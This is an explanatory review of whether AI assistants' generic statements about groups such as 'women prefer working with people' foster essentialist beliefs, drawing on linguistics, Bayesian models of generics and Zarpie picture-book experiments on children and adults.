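# Do conversational AI systems spread essentialist thinking through generic generalizations?

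## The question and the terms it needs

Generic generalizations, or generics, are sentences that describe a category as a whole without saying how many of its members fit the description, such as "girls like pink", "tigers are striped" and "ticks carry Lyme disease". Linguists and philosophers have long tried to work out what makes such sentences true. Psychologists became interested in them because they suspected that people who hear many generics about a group come to see its traits as inborn and its members as very similar. This outlook is called psychological essentialism, and *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) connects it with stereotyping and prejudice in adults.

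Conversational AI systems are a new source of generic generalizations. People ask an assistant (the chat product, as distinct from the language model that runs underneath it) about women, teenagers or Germans, and the grammatical form of the answers varies. The question is whether those answers make users more essentialist. Relevant research comes from linguistics, developmental psychology and the auditing of language models, and these fields sometimes use different words for the same things.

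Take a user who asks, "Why do so few women become engineers?" Suppose the assistant has one imaginary survey of students to go on, in which 60% of the women and 45% of the men said they would rather work with people than with machines. It could report the finding in any of these ways:

- "Women prefer working with people to working with machines."
- "In one survey, 60% of women and 45% of men preferred working with people to working with machines."
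- "Ana, a student in the survey, prefers working with people to working with machines."

The sentence about women in general is a generic. The one with percentages is a quantified statement, which gives the share of the category that has the feature, as a number or a word like "some" or "most". The sentence about Ana is a specific statement, which is about one individual or a definite set of them.

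All three sentences rest on the same survey, but they convey different information. The generic leaves out the 40% of women who did not share the preference and the 45% of men who did. The sentence about Ana leaves out the comparison. A reader who responds differently to these two sentences may therefore be responding to how much each one covers rather than to its grammar, and any experiment on wording has to deal with this.

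Strictly speaking, none of the three explains anything, but the user asked why, so the generic is easy to hear as an explanation, namely that this is how women are. *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a 2011 argument about this by the philosopher Sally Haslanger. In a society where most women defer to men, "women are submissive" might count as true, but saying it could still do harm because it suggests that women are submissive by nature rather than because of their circumstances. A structural explanation points to the circumstances instead, such as laws, wages or discrimination in hiring. A generic can also give a structural explanation, as "women face discrimination in engineering firms" does, so the grammar of an answer and the kind of cause it names can vary independently.

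### How to recognize a generic

Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, distinguish generic sentences, whose noun refers to a category "as an abstract whole", from specific ones, whose noun refers to particular members. The category can be narrow. "Chestnut-backed chickadees eat seeds" is generic although it concerns a single species, while "the dogs on my street are four-legged" is specific, however many dogs live there. By the same rule, "women in their first year of engineering school work hard" is generic, and "the women in my seminar work hard" is specific.

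Generics don't include a count, so a quick check for one is whether the sentence can answer a "how many" question. If someone asks how many ravens are black, "most ravens are black" and "all ravens are black" answer the question, but "ravens are black" does not. How many members listeners still take a generic to cover is a separate matter.

Grammar alone can't identify a generic in English, because generics take several forms and each form also appears in sentences that are not generic. Most of the examples below come from Rhodes and colleagues.

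| Form | Generic | Not generic |
|---|---|---|
| Bare plural (no article) | Boys play football | Boys are playing football outside |
| Indefinite singular | A boy doesn't cry | A boy showed up on my doorstep |
| Definite singular | The lion is a noble beast | The lion roared loudly |
| Mass noun | Milk is white | Milk spilled on the carpet |
| Pronoun | As Americans, we drive on the right | We got caught in a rainstorm |

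Cohen (2022) writes in *Genericity* that the bare plural is the most common of these in English, and that no known language has a construction reserved for generics. Readers use other cues to decide which of the two columns a sentence belongs in. A lasting property ("is intelligent", "knows French") makes the generic reading of a bare plural more likely, and a passing state ("is drunk", "is on the lawn") makes it less likely. Context can override these cues. If a tiger is in view, "the tiger is intelligent" is probably about that tiger.

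Linguists have tests for the doubtful cases. One is to replace the noun with a broader one. "Tigers are on the front lawn" implies that animals are on the front lawn, so it is about some particular tigers, but "tigers are striped" doesn't imply that animals are striped. Another is to insert "usually", which barely changes the meaning of "tigers are striped" but turns "tigers are on the front lawn" into a different claim.

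The forms are not always interchangeable either. "Madrigals are popular" is fine but "a madrigal is popular" is odd, though "a madrigal is polyphonic" is fine. Several linguists conclude that the singular with "a" suits only definitions, rules and properties that seem essential to the category. That would explain why "a woman puts family before career" sounds more like a demand than a description. The definite singular usually requires an established category. "The Coke bottle has a narrow neck" works as a generic, but listeners take "the green bottle has a narrow neck" to be about a particular bottle.

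A word search therefore cannot measure how often an assistant writes generics. A person or a model has to judge sentences in context, and the result depends on the definition used. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing model responses, uses a language model as the judge, with three criteria from Beukeboom (2025): the response names a group, it uses one of a set of grammatical forms, and it attributes enduring characteristics to the group as a whole. These forms include adverbs of quantification, so "women usually prefer working with people" would count, although it would not be a generic under the definitions most linguists use. The two forms differ in meaning, since "books are usually paperbacks" is true and "books are paperbacks" is not. The framework also gives one verdict for a whole response, so a long answer with a single generalization scores the same as one that consists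 of little else. Its "generalizing language" overlaps with the generics studied in the psychology experiments, but its rate cannot be used as the rate of those generics.

### The two strands of essentialism

Psychological essentialism is the belief that the members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are and causes their traits. The term describes what people believe and leaves open whether such natures exist. Gelman calls it a cognitive bias and gives the example of someone who treats the Indian caste system as natural and unchangeable, although it is a social arrangement with a long history. People can hold the belief without knowing what the hidden nature is. For example, a person may feel sure that something inside makes a girl a girl but have no idea what it is.

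Rhodes and colleagues divide the belief into two parts. The first is that the category is a natural kind, a division that exists in the world rather than one drawn by people. Someone who believes this thinks that the category has a sharp boundary and fixed membership, and that its members are alike beneath the surface, so that learning about one is a way to learn about the rest. The second is that something internal, such as blood or genes, makes a person a member and causes the traits that go with membership, so that these traits are inborn and pass from parent to child.

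A person can accept one of these strands without the other. One reader of the engineering answer might move towards treating women as a kind, concluding that they are a distinct sort of person with much the same tastes, but put this down entirely to upbringing. Another might believe in an inner cause, thinking that a liking for machines is inherited, but also think that it varies so widely among women, and among men, that a person's sex is a poor guide to it. Stereotyping is also distinct from essentialism, as Gelman notes. A user who believes that most women dislike machines, and blames the schools, holds a stereotype without an essentialist explanation for it.

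Researchers divide essentialism into different components. The lists that Gelman collects from the literature run from four items to eleven, and she reports no consensus on the right number. Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000), in *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, had people rate 40 social categories on nine elements and also arrived at two dimensions, but somewhat different ones: how far people see a category as a natural kind, and how far they see it as a coherent entity with an inhering core. They therefore group the inner core with coherence, whereas Rhodes and colleagues treat inner causes as a separate strand. Because "natural kind" may mean different things in different papers, it is safer to look at what the participants were asked.

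The switched-at-birth task is a classic test for the causal strand. A newborn rabbit grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit, and participants say whether it will prefer carrots or bananas and whether it will be good at hopping or climbing. "Carrots" and "hopping" are the essentialist answers because they put birth ahead of surroundings. *Gender essentialism in transgender and cisgender children* (Gülgöz, DeMeules and colleagues, 2019) used a version about gender in which a baby girl grows up on an island where only boys and men live. Participants were asked whether she would like to wear dresses, play with dolls, have short hair and play football. Each answer that followed the baby's sex at birth earned one point. The study also included stories in which a girl grows up among girls and women, but a high score on those is weak evidence of essentialism, since upbringing and birth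 predict the same answers.

The choice of trait matters a lot in tasks like this. Gelman describes another version in which children judge whether an adopted child will resemble the birth parents or the adoptive parents in hair color, spoken language, personality, interests and intelligence. The answer "birth parents" is correct for hair color and wrong for language. It is a sign of bias only where it goes beyond what biology supports.

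To test the kind strand, researchers ask different questions. In one, a character from far away and all his friends say that a cat and a dog are the same kind of animal, and the child decides whether they could be right. An essentialist would say no. With adults, researchers often ask how much they agree with written statements. *The Gendered Toy Choice (GTC)*, a 2025 study of parents, used a scale with items such as "Differences between men and women are primarily determined by biology". Such scales are quick and clear, but they measure considered opinions, which one paragraph from a chatbot may be unlikely to change even if it affects how the reader thinks about the next woman they meet.

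A study's findings can depend on its choice of measure. Rhodes and colleagues argue that generics probably affect some components of essentialism more directly than others, and that a null result on one component does not show that generics have no effect on essentialism.

### Four links between an answer and a belief

For assistants to spread essentialist thinking by way of generics, four things have to be true:

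1. Assistants write generics about people.
2. Users take those generics as informative.
3. Users' essentialist beliefs rise as a result.
4. The rise lasts, and is larger than the one that the human-written text they would otherwise read would cause.

Any of these could fail while the others hold, and the evidence for each is of a different sort.

Audits can show whether assistants write generics about people by counting them in model output, but the results are only as good as the prompts used. A model might produce generics freely about animals and software but switch to percentages and caveats when the subject is women or Muslims. It might also respond differently to an auditor's isolated question than it would in the middle of a long conversation about a user's daughter and her choice of degree.

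Users could read a generic and learn nothing from it. Rhodes and colleagues propose that a generic works partly as a clue to what the speaker thinks. A parent who says "boys play baseball" could have said "kids" or "this boy", so the child infers that the parent sees boys as a coherent category with features of its own. It is unclear how this applies to an AI assistant. Users who regard it as a well-read expert may draw the same inference as the child, or a stronger one, while those who regard it as a machine that strings likely words together have less reason to suppose that anyone chose "women" over "some women". The relevant studies show people stereotyped statements from a chatbot and record what they believe and how much they trust the source.

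Showing that generics increase essentialist belief requires experiments that randomly assign people to different wordings and then measure essentialism. Many existing experiments teach people about an invented group, such as "Zarpies", so that prior beliefs cannot explain the result. But people ask assistants about real groups. Adults already have decades of experience and opinion about women, for example, so one more generic may add very little. As Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge, most of the research on how generics lead to essentialism comes from children in the United States whose families are majority-race and middle-class or better off. A reader may also revise a guess about how many women prefer working with people without changing their view of why they do.

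Duration and comparison are the hardest to establish. Follow-up tests days or weeks after exposure can show whether a change lasts. Comparison requires a control group that looks up the same question in an encyclopedia, a newspaper or a forum, since people write generics too and language models learned to write from human text. If the assistant's answer has the same effect as the forum post it replaced, users are no more essentialist than they would have been, and if the post would have had a stronger effect, they are less so. But an assistant is always available, and people may ask it questions they would never have looked up. Its total effect could then exceed that of the older sources even if each sentence had no more effect than a human-written one. Evidence on how much people read from each source therefore matters as much as evidence on the effect of a single answer.

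A single trial could test everything except how often assistants use generics in ordinary output. For some months, some participants would use an assistant that words its statements about groups generically, others would use one that words them specifically, and the rest would use only human-written sources. Researchers would measure both strands of essentialism at the end and again later. Without such a trial, the case has to rest on separate studies that each cover one link, often with different groups, measures and participant ages.

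## What a generic sentence tells its listener

People accept "ravens are black" even though some ravens are albino, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though very few mosquitoes carry it. No single cutoff for the share of members with a feature fits people's judgments of which generics are true, so a generic is not just a loose way of saying how many members have the feature. The sentences below come from *The Language of Generalization* by Tessler and Goodman (2016), and the percentages are their rough estimates.

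| Sentence | Share with the feature | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark | 95% | True |
| Sharks don't eat people | 95% | Odd or false |
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | True |
| Robins are female | 50% | Odd or false |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 5% | True |
| Kangaroos have spots | 5% | False |

In each pair, the same share of the group has the property, but people judge one sentence true and the other false. A listener who believes a generic therefore can't infer that share from the sentence's truth alone, and any estimate they make must come partly from what they already know.

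### Hidden quantifiers and rules

According to *MGen* (2025), a study of naturally occurring generics, the standard view in linguistics is that a generic contains an unpronounced operator, GEN, which works much like "usually". GEN is hard to define, and Cohen considers the candidates. It can't mean "all", because "ravens are black" is true even though some ravens are albino. It can't mean "most" either, because "mammals bear live young" is true although fewer than half of mammals ever do, and "primary school teachers are female" is not true although most of them are.

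A popular fix is to read a generic as a claim about all normal members of a kind. An albino raven isn't normal, so it doesn't count against "ravens are black", while a male teacher is normal, so he does count against "teachers are female". But the theory needs an independent account of what makes a raven normal. It also doesn't easily explain "Bulgarians are good weightlifters", which many people accept without supposing that every normal Bulgarian is a good weightlifter.

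Other linguists hold that a generic states a rule, or ascribes a feature directly to the kind, as "Nevermore is black" ascribes one to a particular raven, rather than saying how many members have the feature. This view fits every example only because it doesn't predict which generics are true. It doesn't explain why lifting weights well would be a feature of Bulgarians as a kind when being female is not a feature of primary school teachers as a kind. One version holds that generics report a culture's stereotypes, but the stereotypical primary school teacher may well be a woman, and people hear generics as claims about the world rather than about opinion.

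Both camps have to explain why a generic sounds false when a group shares a feature only by coincidence. If every Supreme Court justice happened to have an even social security number, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false. So a generic about a group suggests that the group doesn't have the feature by coincidence, whether or not listeners also infer an inner cause.

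*Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) addresses this dispute using language models. It compares thousands of natural generics with quantified sentences, using the probabilities that the models assign to them. These probabilities reflected many known facts about the meaning of quantifiers, which suggests that the method can detect such facts. They also revealed differences between generics and their quantified counterparts, from which the researchers conclude that generics contain no quantifier.

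The argument is strongest against a hidden word with a fixed meaning, such as "most". A hidden quantifier whose strength changed with context would also behave differently from any single spoken quantifier. An earlier study, *Generics are puzzling* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024), found that generics depend more on context than quantified sentences do, and that about 20% of the natural generics it analyzed express only weak generalizations. These findings suggest that the strength of generics does change with context. People may also choose between "ravens are black" and "most ravens are black" for reasons other than literal meaning, such as whether anyone asked for a number, and those choices would affect the probabilities too.

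### Generics as the mind's default

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie starts from psychology instead. She argues that people have a basic way of generalizing from individuals to kinds, already at work in infancy, and that generics express its results. Quantifiers come later and are harder. On her account, how many members must have a feature depends on what sort of feature it is:

- If it is characteristic, meaning the sort of thing one expects to learn about such a kind, some members are enough. Every kind of animal reproduces somehow, so egg-laying qualifies.
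- If it is striking, for instance because it can kill you, a few members are enough, as with mosquitoes and malaria.
- If it is neither, nearly all members must have it, as with "barns are red".

The two lenient cases apply only when the exceptions lack the feature without having a rival feature in its place. A male robin doesn't reproduce by some other method, so he doesn't make "robins lay eggs" false. But "robins are female" fails because being male is a rival to being female.

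Much of the evidence for this view is about learning and memory. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (Rothermund and Deutsch, 2025) reports that children begin to master generics at about three, before they can use quantifiers correctly. Adults misremember quantified statements as generics more often than the reverse, and under time pressure they tend to judge quantified sentences as if they were generic. These findings support the idea that people store facts about categories in generic form, but they don't show that a generic has no threshold, since people could store a vague threshold just as easily.

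People also agree less about generics than the philosophers' examples imply. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019) summarizes an experiment in which adults accepted 96% of generics like "tigers have stripes", 85% of those like "ducks lay eggs" and 77% of those like "sharks attack people". A theory that only classifies sentences as true or false doesn't explain these differences.

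### A listener who does not know the threshold

Tessler and Goodman keep the idea of a threshold. If p is the share of the category that has the feature, "some" is true when p is above 0 and "most" is true when p is above 0.5. A generic is also true when p is above a threshold, but the language doesn't fix its value, much as "tall" requires a greater height for a building than for a person. The listener has a prior, P(p), which reflects how common the feature is in other categories of the same sort.

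Suppose the listener regards every threshold between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true share is p, the generic is true for all thresholds below p, and these make up a fraction p of the possibilities. A share of 0.9 would make the sentence true under nine-tenths of the thresholds, and a share of 0.25 under only a quarter of them. Bayes' rule multiplies this fraction by the prior, which gives the listener's belief after hearing the generic:

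P(p | generic) ∝ p × P(p)

Suppose a listener is about to hear that "Zarpies play the flute". Based on experience of other groups, the listener thinks there is a 0.7 probability that no Zarpies play the flute, a 0.2 probability that a quarter of them do, and a 0.1 probability that nine-tenths of them do.

| Share who play (p) | Belief before, P(p) | p × P(p) | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
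| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 0.14, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The listener's average estimate rises from 0.14 to about 0.67. In general, the increase equals the variance of the prior divided by the old average. A generic therefore changes the listener's estimate a lot when a feature is common in some categories and absent from others, and hardly at all when the feature is about equally common in every category.

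The speaker in this model knows the true share and chooses between the generic and silence. The better option is the one that leads the listener to assign a higher probability to the true share. If a quarter of Zarpies play, that probability is 0.36 after the generic and 0.20 after silence. A rationality parameter controls how reliably the speaker picks the better option. At a value of 1, the speaker chooses in proportion to these two probabilities, and so uses the generic with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.20), or about 0.64. At a value of 5, the speaker uses it with probability of about 0.95.

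So the speaker is right to use the generic by the model's standard, but the listener's average estimate becomes 67% when the truth is 25%. Silence would have left the estimate closer, at 14%. A speaker can therefore be accurate by the ordinary standard for generics and still mislead. This result depends on the speaker having only the generic or silence to choose from. If the speaker can also say "a quarter of Zarpies play the flute," which would make the listener certain of the true figure, the probability of using the generic drops to about 0.23 at a rationality of 1. An assistant that has the survey figures can also state the exact proportion.

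If the only alternative is to say nothing, the speaker favors the generic whenever the share of the category with the property is higher than the listener's prior average. This accounts for most of the puzzling pairs. If half of all animal kinds have no egg-layers and the other half have 50%, the prior average is 25%, and a speaker with a rationality of 1 says "robins lay eggs" with probability 0.67. For "robins are female" the prior average is already 50%, so the sentence adds nothing and the probability is 0.5. Malaria is so rare among animals that a rate of 5% is above the prior average, while a 5% rate of spots among kangaroos is lower than a listener would have guessed. "Sharks don't eat people" is awkward because it would lead the listener to think that no shark ever does. In the case of the justices, Tessler and Goodman take p to be an expectation about the next member, and nobody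 would put the probability that the next justice's number is even above one half.

In Tessler and Goodman's first test, 96 adults agreed or disagreed with 30 generics about animals. Agreement was 93% for the sentences that the researchers had classed in advance as true, 8% for the false ones and 38% for the doubtful ones. Individual sentences were spread over the whole range. The researchers report that their model matched such judgments closely and that simpler models, including one with a fixed threshold, did worse.

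Evidence from another group also shows people trading commonness against distinctiveness. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reanalyze a 2022 study by Ryu and colleagues in which people rated generics from -3 (reject) to +3 (accept). For sentences that ascribe a feature to a category, the ratings followed this equation:

acceptability = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P × C)

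P is the percentage expected to have the feature. C, on a scale from -3 to +3, is how strongly the feature points to the category. By this equation, a feature with a P of 90 and a C of 0 scores about 1.8, and one with a P of 5 and a C of 3 scores about 1.7, so a rare but distinctive feature scores almost as high as a common but uninformative one. The equation explains 55% of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest seems to depend on whether the feature is characteristic, since people reject "Canadians are right-handed" although most Canadians are. Abassy and colleagues tested twelve language models, which combined the two factors in much the same way, though less clearly. A model may therefore also accept a generic that is true of only a minority of a group if the feature sets the group apart.

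### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

Experiments have also found a gap between what a speaker needs to assert a generic and what a listener concludes from it. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 study in which Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman measured this gap using invented animals. Some participants read a generic such as "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the generic was true. The first group's estimates averaged about 95%, while the percentages at which the second group judged the generic true averaged about 70%.

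The second figure averages all the levels a participant accepted, so someone who said "true" every time, even at 10%, would score 50%. It doesn't mean that people require 70% before they accept a generic. The two figures are still comparable, because sentences with "most" went through the same procedure and their two averages were equal. The gap was specific to generics and disappeared for temporary features such as muddy feathers. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) later found the same gap in children.

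Cella and colleagues tested whether the gap found with lorches also appears for groups of people, whose members might seem too varied for such sweeping inferences. They ran four preregistered studies with 665 American adults. In the first, with 112 participants, they repeated the animal experiment with a 100% level added and again found a large gap (d = 1.98). In the second, 213 participants read about either animals or groups of people on an island the size of Alaska, with features such as "sleep under trees" and "have large tonsils". The gap was again large, and it was no smaller for people than for animals.

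Generics led to equally broad conclusions about groups of people and about animals, even though people started from different expectations. In a supplementary study, participants learned that three members of a category had a feature and said how widely they would extend it to the other members. When they heard no generic, they extended it less widely for groups of people than for animals.

This is a problem for Tessler and Goodman, whose listener should use those expectations to interpret the generic. They could reply that only part of the prior matters. In the flute example, a stronger belief that nobody plays would lower the starting average, but it would have no effect once the generic had ruled out that case. This reply doesn't help much here, because three members with the feature also rule out that case. A better defense may be that estimates close to 100% leave little room for a difference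 between people and animals.

People required different evidence for generics about human groups than for generics about animals. In the third study, with 229 participants, people were 17 percentage points more likely to accept a generic about a human group than one about an animal when only 10% of members had the feature. At 70%, 90% and 100%, they were 9 to 13 points less likely to accept it. The second study found a weaker version of the same pattern, with no significant difference at any single level. The fourth, with 111 participants, found that generics about people were more acceptable overall, but it used different features for people and animals. If the low-prevalence result holds up, it is worrying, because generics mislead most when few members have the feature.

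All of these groups were invented, but Novoa and colleagues (2023), in *Generically partisan*, studied American political parties, about which participants already had opinions. People accepted generics such as "Democrats favor affirmative action" when they thought the view was more common in that party than in the other, even if they estimated that well below half of the party held it. So prior knowledge doesn't stop people from accepting generics on weak evidence. The comparison with the other party seems to explain much of this acceptance, as it does in the model.

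### Dangerous and distinctive features

In 2017 Leslie applied her account of striking features to minorities. She argued that a few shocking acts by members of a minority can lead others to generalize about the whole group, much as a few attacks lead people to generalize about sharks. The 2010 experiment seemed to support this, because participants accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive features more readily than generics about neutral ones.

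Later results are mixed. Cella and colleagues point out that the sentences about dangerous features in that experiment were longer than the neutral ones, and that they or the sentences around them also stressed distinctiveness. Their third study compared dangerous features ("hunt strangers", "carry a deadly virus") with neutral ones in sentences of similar length, and danger did not affect acceptance. Nor did it in their fourth study, which reused the original animal sentences. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) did find in three preregistered experiments that danger raises acceptance, but they think earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Danger probably makes people slightly more likely to accept a generic, perhaps mainly when the feature is also distinctive.

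Danger had a clearer effect on what people inferred. In the third study by Cella and colleagues, participants gave lower prevalence estimates for dangerous generics than for neutral ones. Tessler and Goodman's model predicts this, because dangerous features are rare in most categories, so listeners start with a low prior. Listeners may also take "ticks carry Lyme disease" to mean that ticks are liable to carry it, which implies little about how many do. A frightening generic about a group may therefore inflate readers' estimates less than a neutral one, though a smaller overestimate of how many members are violent could still do more harm.

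Distinctiveness has better support, but researchers disagree about how it works. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes that a generic is assertable to the degree that the feature is more common in the group than in the alternatives, measured as the share of the group that has it minus the share of the alternatives that do. By that measure, the order in which a person learns about the groups shouldn't matter, but Rothermund and Deutsch found that it does. In their first experiment, 219 participants learned about eight members of one invented kind of sea creature and then eight of another. Each trait belonged to 25%, 50% or 75% of a kind, and was either unique to that kind or equally common in both. Participants accepted generics about unique traits more often than generics about shared ones, but only for the kind they had learned about second.

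Rothermund and Deutsch explain this by the order in which people learn categories. People have nothing to compare the first category with, but they notice how the second differs from it. The researchers note that people usually learn about minorities and out-groups second. If the explanation holds for social groups as well as sea creatures, people will most readily accept generics about traits that make a minority look different from the majority, even when only some of its members have those traits.

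## Experiments comparing generic, quantified and specific wording

To find out whether wording affects essentialism, researchers have to ask about more than the trait the sentence mentions. Someone who hears that Zarpies play the flute might conclude that nearly all of them do, and still see Zarpies as an ordinary mix of people who share a hobby.

### The picture-book method

In most of the experiments, participants go through a picture book about an invented group, and several experiments use the same materials. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek made one such book for *Cultural transmission of social essentialism* (2012), about people called Zarpies. Each of its 16 pages shows a different Zarpie with one unusual feature, such as eating flowers. The Zarpies vary in race, age and sex, so participants can't take "Zarpie" as another name for a group they already know.

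Everyone sees the same pictures, but chance decides which of these sentences goes with them:

- "Zarpies love to eat flowers."
- "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers."
- "This one loves to eat flowers."

The main test compares the generic wording with "this Zarpie", because both use the same picture, feature and name. The version without the name shows whether labeling people as Zarpies has an effect of its own.

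Participants then answer questions such as these, which cover the two strands of essentialism.

| Question | Essentialist answer | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| A Zarpie's baby grows up with a mother who isn't a Zarpie. Which mother will it take after? | The Zarpie mother | Inner cause |
| This Zarpie is painting its hands yellow. What percentage of Zarpies do that? | A high percentage | Kind |
| Can a Zarpie turn into something else? | No | Kind |

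When a question has two possible answers, researchers usually calculate the share of essentialist answers in each group of participants. When participants answer with a percentage, researchers average the answers. The effect of wording is the difference between the groups' results, not how essentialist any participant is. If 45% of answers were essentialist after generic statements and 30% after specific ones, the generic wording would have had a sizable effect, even though most answers in both groups were not essentialist.

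### Generic against specific wording

Gelman, Ware and Kleinberg (2010), in *Effects of generic language on category content and structure*, used an early version of the experiment in which Zarpies were animals. Across three experiments, they taught four-year-olds and adults a series of facts about Zarpies in the three wordings. They measured how strongly participants associated the facts with the category and how far they treated the category as having an essence. Adults who had heard generics scored higher on both measures than adults who had heard either kind of specific statement. The effect on children was weaker and required more exposure.

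Generic wording therefore affects adults too, which matters because early work on generics mostly studied how children acquire their ideas. But animal species do inherit most of their features, so it is sensible for an adult to conclude that Zarpies, an unfamiliar animal, are born disliking ice cream. Reasoning this way about a group of people is much more questionable.

Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek made that change in 2012. They again tested young children and adults, asking among other things whether an adopted Zarpie would have the characteristics of its Zarpie birth mother or its adoptive mother. Both age groups gave more essentialist answers after generics than after specific statements, whether or not the specific statements named the group.

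Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes (2021) tested the effect on a larger scale in *Does It Matter How We Speak About Social Kinds?*, a preregistered online experiment with 204 children aged four and a half to eight. Generics strengthened children's beliefs that something inside Zarpies causes their features and that the line between Zarpies and other people is fixed. These beliefs belong to different strands of essentialism, so in this experiment the wording did more than make Zarpies seem alike. Other experiments have found a much narrower effect. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) argue that generics mark a category as a kind without necessarily implying that it has an essence.

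### From essentialist beliefs to generics

A third study by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek tested the reverse effect, that of essentialist beliefs on the use of generics. They told some parents that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people with their own biological and cultural traits, then had them talk about Zarpies with their children. According to *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a critical review by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, these parents produced more than twice as many generics about Zarpies as they would have otherwise.

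Together, the three studies describe how essentialist beliefs can pass from parent to child. Parents who essentialize a group use more generics about it, and children who hear generics about a group essentialize it more. The parent doesn't have to mention essences or intend to teach anything.

However, the link from essentialist belief to generic wording is less certain than the doubling suggests. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Bailey and Knobe gave people biological, essentialist descriptions of invented groups and found that they were no more willing to endorse generics about those groups. Both results could be right, because endorsing someone else's sentence is a different task from choosing words in conversation. A parent who thinks of Zarpies as a kind may find it more natural to talk about the kind than about the individual on the page.

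The parents' study also makes research on real families harder to interpret. *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* (2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Children whose parents used more generics about gender had more essentialist and stereotyped views. But if essentialist beliefs lead parents to use generics, these parents may also have conveyed their beliefs in other ways, such as through the toys they buy or the behavior they praise. The correlation would then appear even if the generics themselves had no effect on the children. Only randomly assigning the wording can separate these possibilities, which is much easier to do for an invented group like Zarpies than for girls and boys.

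### Specific statements are not neutral

When participants essentialize Zarpies more after hearing generics than after hearing specific statements, the generics may have increased essentialism, the specific statements may have reduced it, or both. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment needs a baseline group that hears neither kind of statement.

In *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements*, Zhang, Leslie and colleagues randomly assigned 284 American adults to three groups. Two groups watched a narrated video of the 16-page Zarpie book, one with generics and the other with specific statements. The third, a baseline group, saw what Zarpies look like but not the book. Everyone then imagined meeting a Zarpie with a feature that the book had not covered, such as painting their hands yellow, and estimated what percentage of Zarpies had it. They did this for 16 features.

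Compared with baseline, generics raised estimates by 0.37 on the log-odds scale used in the analysis, and specific statements lowered them by 0.46. Someone who would otherwise have guessed 40% would guess about 49% after generics and 30% after specific statements. An experiment without the baseline would have found a gap of 19 percentage points without showing that generics accounted for less than half of it.

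The baseline is also an imperfect comparison because the people in it had not seen the book's pictures of 16 Zarpies, each with a different oddity. The pictures may themselves suggest that Zarpies vary a lot. If so, they caused part of the fall after specific statements. The generics had to counteract the same pictures, so their effect would be larger than the comparison with the baseline implies. A condition with pictures and no sentences would test this. The book's title also changed with the wording, from "All About Zarpies" to "Look at this Zarpie!", which could have affected people's expectations. Zhang and colleagues report that they have since found the effect without book covers, in work that also varied the number of generics and specific statements.

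This experiment was not preregistered and measured only one component of essentialism, inductive potential, which is how far people generalize from one member of a category to the rest. Participants were not asked whether Zarpies are born with their features. Still, the experiment raises doubts about how to interpret the older results. Comparing a generic statement with a specific one is a fair way to decide which of the two an assistant should write, but a poor way to decide whether users would have been less essentialist if they had never asked the assistant.

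### Why "this Zarpie" lowers expectations

The sentence "this Zarpie loves to eat flowers" literally describes only one Zarpie. Zhang and colleagues explain its effect with a model of a listener who considers why the speaker chose that sentence. Their model concerns the category as a whole, whereas Tessler and Goodman's concerns the feature mentioned in the generic.

Some features in the model are linked to the kind, meaning that they are more common among its members than they would otherwise be. A category's coherence is the probability that any one of its features is linked to it. Climbers, who may share a lifestyle as well as a sport, would have high coherence, and pedestrians low coherence. The generic statement is true only if flower-eating is linked to Zarpies, whereas the specific statement is true if the Zarpie in the picture eats flowers.

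Suppose the speaker knows whether flower-eating is linked to Zarpies, and the listener initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely. If the feature is linked, the generic gives the listener the right answer, while the specific statement leaves them at 50%. If it isn't linked, the generic would give them the wrong answer, so the specific statement is better. A listener who expects the speaker to choose well can therefore infer from "this Zarpie" that the speaker had a reason to avoid "Zarpies", and that flower-eating is probably just something this one does.

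Each sentence then tells the listener something about the category, much as each toss of a coin tells an observer something about the coin's bias. If the listener starts with no idea of the coherence, and the speaker almost always chooses the better sentence, the expected coherence after hearing g generics and s specific statements, all about different features, is very close to:

(g + 1) / (g + s + 2)

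The calculation gives 0.5 when the listener has heard no sentences. One generic raises this to 0.67, and 16 generics raise it to 0.94. Sixteen specific statements alone give 0.06. A mix of eight generic and eight specific statements also gives 0.5.

This implies that the effect of an assistant's answer depends on the proportion of generic to specific sentences as well as the number of generics. Three generics about teenagers should have less effect among ten sentences about particular teenagers than on their own. It also implies that the first few generics about an unfamiliar group have most of the effect.

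The fit between the model and the data is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model had a lot of freedom to match the averages. To turn coherence into percentages, Zhang and colleagues fitted two separate distributions for each of the 16 test features, one for when the feature is linked to the kind and one for when it is not. The model's correct prediction of the direction of both shifts is more convincing. Researchers had no obvious reason to expect the fall after specific statements, since using the name "Zarpie" 16 times could just as easily have made the category seem more important.

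### Quantified statements

An assistant that avoids a generic will often write a quantified statement instead, such as one about "most women in the survey" or "60% of women". A user who asks why so few women become engineers wants to know about women as a group, so a sentence about one particular woman doesn't answer the question. The comparison between generic and quantified wording is therefore the most relevant one for assistants, but very few experiments on essentialism have made it.

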